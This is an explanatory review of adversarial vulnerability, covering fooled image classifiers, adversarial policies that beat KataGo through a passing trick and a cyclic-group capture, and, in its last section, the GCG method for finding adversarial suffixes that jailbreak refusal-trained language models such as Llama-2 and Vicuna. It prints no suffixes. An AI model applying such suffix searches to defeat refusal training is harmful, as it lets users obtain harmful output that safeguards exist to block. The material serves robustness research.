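# Adversarial Vulnerability in Language Models and Superhuman Go Programs

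## Adversarial inputs, features and concepts

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a machine-learning system fail where ordinary inputs of the same kind would not. Modern research on such inputs began with image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "bus" or "dog". Researchers have since found adversarial inputs for game-playing programs and language models, including systems that outperform people at their task. These inputs matter for AI safety because developers mostly measure average-case performance, how well a system does on typical inputs. This can be excellent even when worst-case performance, on inputs that an opponent picks, is very poor. Adversarial inputs also raise the question of whether a network that gives the same answers as people has learned the same concepts.

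### Images that fool classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) set out the procedure that much later work refines. They took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r to the pixels that made the network assign that label to x + r. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of examples, altered photographs of unrelated subjects were all labelled "ostrich".

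Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them barely readable, the network still got 51% right. Changes chosen to fool the network, about one-sixteenth as large, brought accuracy to zero. A person would struggle with the noisy digits but easily read the altered ones, which is why many researchers took adversarial images as a sign that networks do not see as people do. The same altered images also fooled many networks that had a different design or were trained on data that did not overlap with the first network's. An attack is said to transfer when it succeeds on a system it was not built for.

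More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not solved it. The main defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with undefended ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust network labelled 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best undefended network reached 99.5% on ordinary images. Scale and general ability have not removed the weakness either. The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) misled ten leading commercial models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, with an average success rate of 77.1%.

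### Useful features that people cannot see

An influential explanation of all this puts the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from a task with two labels, y = +1 or y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to average zero with a variance of one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

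E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make, from some set Δ of allowed changes:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but a small change to the input can reverse that correlation. Suppose "furriness" separates dogs from cats with an average score of 0.8, and some faint texture does so with an average of 0.1. If an invisible change to the image can lower either score by 0.3, furriness still indicates the correct animal, at 0.5, but the texture now indicates the wrong one, at −0.2. Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, so a network will learn thousands of faint textures if they help, and an attacker can then reverse them all at once.

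Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by modifying training sets. In one experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build a replacement for each CIFAR-10 training image. They started with a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. The replacement kept the original's label, so in principle only features that the robust network used still predicted the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, was partly robust to attack. Replacements built from a standard network did not produce this robustness.

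| How the network learned | Ordinary test images | Under attack, size 0.25 | Under attack, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

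The effect in the third row is real but limited. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a different, harsher kind of attack. Adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy, but ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave only 2.0%. The paper found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. When the new labels were assigned at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a set of nine broad animal classes.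 In a harder version, each class always received the label of the next one, so the visible content of each image was consistently paired with the wrong label. The network still scored 43.7% and 64.4% on the two datasets.

So the tiny alterations carried information that holds for unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are sensitive to patterns that generalise well, and that these patterns are brittle only by a human standard of similarity, which ordinary training does not impose. This also explains why an attack made for one network can transfer to another, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar patterns. In support, they found that transferred attacks most often fooled the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled images.

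### Bugs, shortcuts and interference

Some adversarial images do not fit that account because they exploit accidents of one particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten related networks. The resulting attacks worked on their target 98.6% of the time but on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard attacks worked on the new network 52.1% of the time. In a repeat of the mislabelling experiment, a network trained on Nakkiran's altered images learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary images, on which it scored 2.5%. Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the real data.

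In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, said that they had never meant to exclude bugs, only to claim that fixing them would not be enough. They conceded that non-robust features still lacked a precise definition. Crawford and colleagues later made a rough estimate of the proportions of bugs and features by checking whether each attack also shifted the outputs of four copies of the network trained from different random starting points. Very small alterations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly manipulated features that all the copies shared.

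Researchers also dispute whether those shared features deserve the name. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when systems learn from images without labels, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts for supervised learning. Non-robust features can also do harm when no attacker is present. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which these features mislead standard networks and robust networks do better.

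Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features must then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects until they overwhelm the targeted feature. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 internal units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. If they are right, a perturbation that looks like static could work through interference among ordinary features, and we could infer little from its strange appearance about what the network has learned to recognise.

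### Whether people respond to the same patterns

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people perceive these patterns at all. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably guess which label a machine would give to images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement was weak, and that it fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for which images people saw and which answers they could choose from. Many of those images looked odd even before close inspection. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used subtler changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat when the photograph showed something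 else. People favoured the version that networks classified as a cat by a few percentage points. This suggests that people do perceive something of the changes that determine a network's answer, but that these changes barely affect their choices.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that robust networks can categorize images differently from people. The study generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of other people predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6–51.3% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair matched a person's choice, the other did not. It is more informative that none of the four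 did better than the rest, and that 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

A different measurement makes the gap look far larger. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled images that a network confidently placed in one class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. The images the network classified as cats looked like static and varied in about 3,060 of these directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. For the most robust networks, the number was about 250. These results call for some caution because, as Reznik and colleagues point out about fooling images in general, classifiers are trained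 to tell cats from trucks but not from noise.

### How a Go program chooses its moves

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

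An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves one's own stones without a liberty, unless the move captures something. An opponent can therefore fill a group's only eye only to complete a capture, after all the group's outside liberties are gone. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because filling one leaves the other as a liberty. A group that cannot make two eyes usually dies, though it may survive by capturing the stones around it first. The number of liberties on each side decides which is captured first. Much of a player's skill is judging which groups are safe.

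Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. People then agree on which stones are dead and count the territory. Programs need rules that work without agreement. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes the usual ones, under which an empty region that borders both colours counts for neither player, even where any human would call the intruding stones dead.

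The strongest programs, including the open-source KataGo, follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search uses both. Starting from the current position, it follows moves it has already examined, favouring those that the policy head rates highly and that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a new position. The value head scores that position, and the search uses the score to update its estimate of every move on the path. Each pass is called a visit, so the number of visits is the number of positions the program examines before it moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates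 that KataGo plays like a top-100 European player without search and is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits.

During training, the program plays against itself, the policy learns to imitate the moves that the search selects, and the value network learns to predict who won. Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training examples. KataGo's designers gave it some hand-made inputs, but it learns which groups are safe largely from its own games, which contain only positions that arise from its style of play. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with an adversarial policy, which is trained to provoke one opponent's mistakes rather than to play well.

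### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During pretraining, developers adjust the network to raise the probability of the token that came next in an enormous body of text. That text contains both instructions for doing harm and objections to them, so a model at this stage may continue a harmful request with either.

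Developers then give the model refusal training, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They commonly also have the model produce several answers, have people or another model judge them, and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. This training makes the tokens of a refusal the likely continuation after certain requests, but it does not guarantee one. Companies often add separate filters around the model. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to do what refusal training taught it to refuse. One kind is the adversarial suffix, a string of tokens found by automated search and added to the end of the request.

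Definitions from image research must be adapted for language models and Go. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly, and a human reader can easily see gibberish added to the end of a request, though the request's meaning stays the same to them. In Go, the attacker does not alter the input but reaches unusual positions through legal moves. Calling a feature non-robust in either setting therefore requires first deciding which changes are allowed.

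### Three readings of a failure

A failure alone is not enough to determine whether capable systems that fail in these ways rely on concepts unlike human ones, because quite different faults inside a system could produce the same mistake.

The system may have an approximate concept that matches the human one only on common inputs. For example, a classifier that learned "cow" from photographs of cows in meadows may have learned something closer to "large animal on grass". If so, failures should be concentrated in a class of rare inputs that people can describe, such as cows on beaches. Researchers inspecting the network should find nothing that tracks the true concept on those inputs, and training on more such inputs should reduce the failures.

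On another reading, the system represents the concept, but the input stops it from governing behaviour. Evidence for this would include a model whose internal activations still represent a request as harmful while it complies. This would not be enough on its own, since a network can carry information that it never uses. Researchers would also have to show that strengthening the link between the concept and the behaviour restores the refusal.

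The remaining possibility is a non-human feature, a pattern that people do not perceive or use, as in the mislabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Three signs point to such a feature: the pattern means nothing to people, it fools independently trained systems, and a new system trained on it alone learns something true about ordinary inputs. An attack like Nakkiran's, which lacks the last two signs, is evidence against this explanation. Such a feature need not be an error. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is too coarse, or because they cannot perceive regularities spread across a whole image.

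The readings can overlap, since a stand-in for "cow" might consist of patterns that nobody can see. Some popular evidence also fits both. For example, the same attack could work on two systems because they learned a crude stand-in from similar data, or just as easily because they learned an invisible texture from it.

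## Experiments that beat superhuman Go programs

Game theory has an exact measure of worst-case performance, called exploitability. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and score a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Suppose one player always follows a fixed strategy π, while the other knows π and picks the strategy that scores best against it, known as the best response, b(π). The exploitability of π is this opponent's average score u, minus the score v* that it would get if both sides played perfectly:

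exploitability(π) = u( b(π), π ) − v*

In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play means choosing at random. Each side then averages 0, so v* = 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper and has an exploitability of 1. Choosing at random reduces exploitability to 0, but the player then does no better against a weak opponent than against a strong one.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires covering every position that the game can reach. According to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022), researchers have done this for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, but Go has about 10^170. For larger games, researchers train an opponent against the fixed player and record how often it wins. If the opponent wins 90% of the time in a game where v* = 0, its average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the player's exploitability is at least 0.8. A better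 opponent might still exist, so this method can prove that a program is exploitable but not that it is safe.

### Why self-play seemed to offer protection

In one idealised version of self-play, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the mixture of strategies the other has used so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge on a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so exploitability is zero. Intuitively, a weakness cannot last because the opponent will keep exploiting it until the player fixes it.

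In practice, KataGo improves a little at a time against opponents much like itself, so it learns to handle only the weaknesses those opponents happen to exploit. Training can also go in circles, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back again. Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that such circles become rarer in games like Go as skill increases. If so, a program stronger than any human should not lose to an opponent that beginners can beat.

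### Earlier attacks on robots and on AlphaZero

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues found opponents of this kind in contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the original blocker.

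To find out why, they blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary in 99% of games. The adversary had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner observed. A blocker that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to win.

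The attack's success varied by contest and by victim. In a sumo contest, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three victims usually fell over trying to tackle it, but against the other two it did worse than a normal opponent. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where an opponent has fewer ways to vary its position.

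Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero at Go. They trained their attacker first against the replica without search, and then against versions that examined 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games against the version without search and 65% against the version that examined 800 positions. They estimate that the 800-position version's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

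Before introducing this gradual build-up, Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value head was trained. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between them but lost about 40% of its games to its attacker, compared with 20% for the weaker version. Developers who chose the winner of the head-to-head games would have picked the more exploitable version.

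### How the attack on KataGo works

Wang and colleagues chose a harder target, the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, and gave it enough search to make it clearly superhuman. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, as anyone can with an open-source program, but could not read or change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

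A team could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program, but that would reveal little about KataGo's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the computing power they used and checked whether the adversary played Go well in general. By their measurements, each evaluation of the adversary's small network takes about one forty-eighth as much computation as an evaluation of KataGo's.

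The adversary trained much like AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself and learned only from its own turns. Its network began with random weights and at first lost almost every game. It could still learn from defeats because, like KataGo's network, it also had to predict outcomes such as which player would own each point at the end of the game.

The adversary's search needed changing too. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it will reject any trap that a competent player would see. Wang and colleagues had the adversary consult KataGo's network instead. Wherever it was KataGo's turn in an imagined line of play, the search drew a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy head. On its own turns, it followed the move c with the highest value of

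V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already explored after c, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to c, N is the number of positions explored from the current point, and n(c) is the number of those that come after c. The constant α sets the weight given to exploration. A promising move that the search has hardly tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as n(c) grows. KataGo uses a rule of the same form, but the adversary's counts and averages exclude unfinished positions where it is KataGo's turn.

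This method underestimates KataGo by assuming it moves without searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of its imagined turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues mostly used the first method, with 600 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary against weaker opponents because it would have learned little from losing every game. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the researchers moved the adversary on to a later network whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network playing without search, they increased that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

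### The passing trick

The first adversary took a corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, which it left to KataGo. Then it passed. KataGo, which a human would judge to have far more territory, also passed, and the game ended. But computer scoring left the scattered stones on the board, so most of KataGo's territory didn't count, and the adversary won with its corner. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

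KataGo's evaluations in these games were badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it won only three, but its value head gave it at least a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move, and it predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit because it works only under computer scoring. The objection has some force, since two people looking at the final board would agree that KataGo had won. But KataGo had trained on these rules more often than on any others, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that make it pass in a more human way. KataGo therefore failed at the objective it was trained for, though its loss is little evidence about whether it can judge which stones are safe.

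The trick was also easy to defeat. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, although the rate rose to 88% when the adversary used the more accurate model of KataGo's search. By 32 visits, the trick no longer worked. Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

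### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. It won by capturing a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a large closed ring. It beat the original KataGo just as reliably, so the patch had not caused the weakness.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
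| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could easily be chance, but the decline from 97.3% is too large for that. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, while the adversary was still examining 600 positions.

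Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. Their estimate is a minimum, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary played about a million games in training, compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

One game against KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits, shows the usual course of the attack. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

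At move 20, White started to build a small group in one quarter of the board. An experienced player would normally call this group dead. Elsewhere White kept mostly to the second and third lines from the edge, so Black's influence spread across the centre. Black's stones gradually closed around the small White group. From move 74, White began to use those apparently dead stones as the inner part of a trap. Over the next hundred moves or so, White also surrounded Black from the outside, until Black's stones formed a ring with White stones inside and outside it.

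Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving moves. Black played elsewhere and could not recover after move 189, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

In games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. It often collapsed only one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal play.

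The attack depends on a single capture. *Cyclic attack*, a collection of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, includes eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

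The team's Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every game, the adversary had created a ring or a ring missing one stone. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, sometimes because the adversary's search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though usually with moves it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game.

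### How far more search helps

KataGo finds some of the saving moves if it searches longer. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and examined the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 50,000 visits, it preferred a correct move in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 visits, it did so in eight.

These positions came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final adversary trained against far more search. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins against opponents using less search. A longer gap makes the capture harder for a search to find in time. In another test, the team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits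 and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

Search therefore makes the attack harder but does not remove the weakness. One reason may be that the search relies on the same value head that misevaluates the ring. If the value head also rates every position a few moves ahead as safe, examining more of them will not help until the search reaches the capture.

### A program that beginners can beat

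The adversaries are very weak Go players. A novice on the team beat both the passing and the cyclic adversary. Over a month on KGS, an online Go server, the cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call this relationship non-transitive. A single rating scale cannot describe it, because on such a scale, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. The amateurs' wins also rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the adversary had become a better Go player than KataGo with less compute.

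This evidence has two weak points. First, when the adversary played people, it was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it had a poor model of its opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much. Second, they estimated KataGo's strength by chaining ratings from games between programs and people, which assumes the transitivity that their adversary violates. But the estimated margin is wide. They put KataGo, at only 512 visits, more than 600 rating points above the top human player, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

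### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These are low rates for an attack that nearly always beats KataGo, but a 17-kyu player should never win such games. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's moves, which its opponents often didn't play.

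Attacks did not always transfer even between KataGo's own networks. As the passing adversary trained against the final network, its win rate against an earlier, weaker one fell to about 22%. The cyclic adversary showed a similar pattern against a very early network. The team's Go expert thought that this network did not recognize the trap but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group.

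The strongest evidence that other programs share the weakness comes from games played by people. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine first built a small group for the program to surround. Once the program's stones formed a ring, Pelrine surrounded them and made the capture certain before the program defended. Pelrine also held enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reports that Pelrine played moves in the corners as a distraction, and that Pelrine called the tactic "not completely trivial" to learn but not "super-difficult" either.

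Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS and had no connection with the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. In further games on KGS, Pelrine gave the program three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art.

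Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days, but these wins show that anyone who can follow a short explanation can now exploit it without access to the network. The weakness therefore cannot depend on an exact sequence of moves or on a pattern too fine for people to see. People can describe the class of positions in which the programs fail and judge those positions correctly. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned an approximate concept of a safe group, although wins and losses alone cannot establish what the networks represent.

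### What the experiments leave open

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack might succeed because of odd play in general rather than a specific weakness. They wrote several simple strategies by hand, such as playing random moves around the edge, filling the board in a spiral, and mirroring the opponent. None of these worked well against the patched KataGo, even when it did not search. Without search, the unpatched KataGo lost 45% of its games as Black to random moves around the edge, and one earlier network lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. Search made such losses rare. They are further evidence that the unpatched networks handled the end of the game poorly under computer scoring.

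KataGo's network also stayed fixed throughout each experiment, so the win rates were measured on a system that did not learn from its defeats. The figures here apply to networks from before December 2022, when KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training. The experiments also cannot show how many other weaknesses exist, because a search that stops at its first success will miss any that are harder to find. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.

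Go programs had known weaknesses before the cyclic attack. They often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on stones far away. KataGo's developers dealt with this by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's inputs. Wang and colleagues also describe a hand-built position that Black can always win by connecting groups in an obvious way. KataGo, playing both sides, lost it as Black 40% of the time. The cyclic attack differs because an opponent can set it up from an empty board, without an exact sequence of moves, and can win with it even against a program that searches deeply.

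### Exploits in other games

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The robot contests suggest that the problem is wider, but the robots attacked were far from superhuman, and a small error can make a running robot fall over, which has no equivalent in Go.

Poker offers a closer comparison. Timbers and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Slumbot's designer had trained it with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method designed to find an equilibrium strategy directly. The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained won an average of 1.26 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The program would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand by folding every time. An earlier attack, which relied on poker-specific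 rules, had won as much as 4.02 big blinds per hand when its designers restricted it to checking or calling in the first two rounds.

So methods other than AlphaZero-style self-play can also produce strong but exploitable programs. The poker attackers, however, had an advantage that no human opponent would have. They knew Slumbot's full strategy, so they could calculate from its bets how likely it was to hold each possible hand.

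## Experiments that jailbreak language models with optimised suffixes

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Researchers tried to automate the work, but their searches mostly failed against models with refusal training. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a search that reliably found adversarial suffixes. Researchers still treat their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), as the standard one to test or improve. Their results on commercial models are now out of date. Zou, Wang and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working.

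### Getting the reply to open by agreeing

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply with a short target sentence agreeing to the request and restating it. They targeted only the opening because most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix tied to one particular answer would be useless for other requests. Once a reply has opened by agreeing, its most likely continuation is usually the harmful answer. The target sentence restates the request because a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

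Call the tokens of the target opening t₁ to tₘ and the suffix s. The search looks for the s that minimises the loss

L(s) = − Σ log p( tᵢ | request, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the opening, and it grows as any token in the opening becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives the first word of agreement a probability of 1%, and each of the next three words a probability of 90% given the words before it. With natural logarithms, the first word adds 4.6 to the loss and the other three together add 0.3.

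Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, found that the first token is the hard part of real searches. When they searched for that token alone before working on the rest, the success rate on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, rose from 19.5% to 39.0% with the same number of search steps.

### Searching over tokens

To attack an image classifier, researchers compute a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They then adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack. This does not work on text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Trying every possible string is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^45 different strings of ten tokens. Zou and colleagues found the attack relatively trivial when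 they could adjust the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, so an attacker cannot enter them in a chat window, where the only input is text.

GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix and treats the choice of token at each position as if it could vary continuously. This lets it use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower the loss. These estimates are often wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist to measure the actual loss for each swap, keeps the best one, and repeats.

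An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in nearly the same way but picked one position in advance and considered swaps only there. GCG considers swaps at all positions at once. This change raised the success rate from 3% to 57% when Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2 produce exact harmful sentences.

### One suffix for many requests and models

To build a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests and chose the swap that lowered the total. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which worked better than starting with the whole set. They could also add up the losses of several models, if the models split text into the same tokens.

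Searching for longer did not always make a suffix work better on other models. In a run against four open models, the suffix became more successful on other companies' models during the first half of the search and then less successful, even though its loss on the four models kept falling. The later swaps had apparently fitted the suffix to quirks of those four models.

### Results on open models

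Zou and colleagues also built a test set, AdvBench. It contains 500 harmful sentences, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. They ran the main tests on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and of Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

| Test | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
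|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentences, a separate search for each | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful requests, a separate suffix for each | 99% | 56% |
| One shared suffix, on the 25 requests used to build it | 100% | 88% |
| The same shared suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

The last row shows that a suffix need not depend on the wording of the requests it was built for. On Llama-2, one shared suffix even did better than suffixes optimised for each request, which may be partly due to luck in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the shared-suffix test on Llama-2 with three separate searches. Their best suffix worked on 84.6% of the requests used to build it, close to the original 88%, but the average was 50.0%. On new requests, the best suffix reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%.

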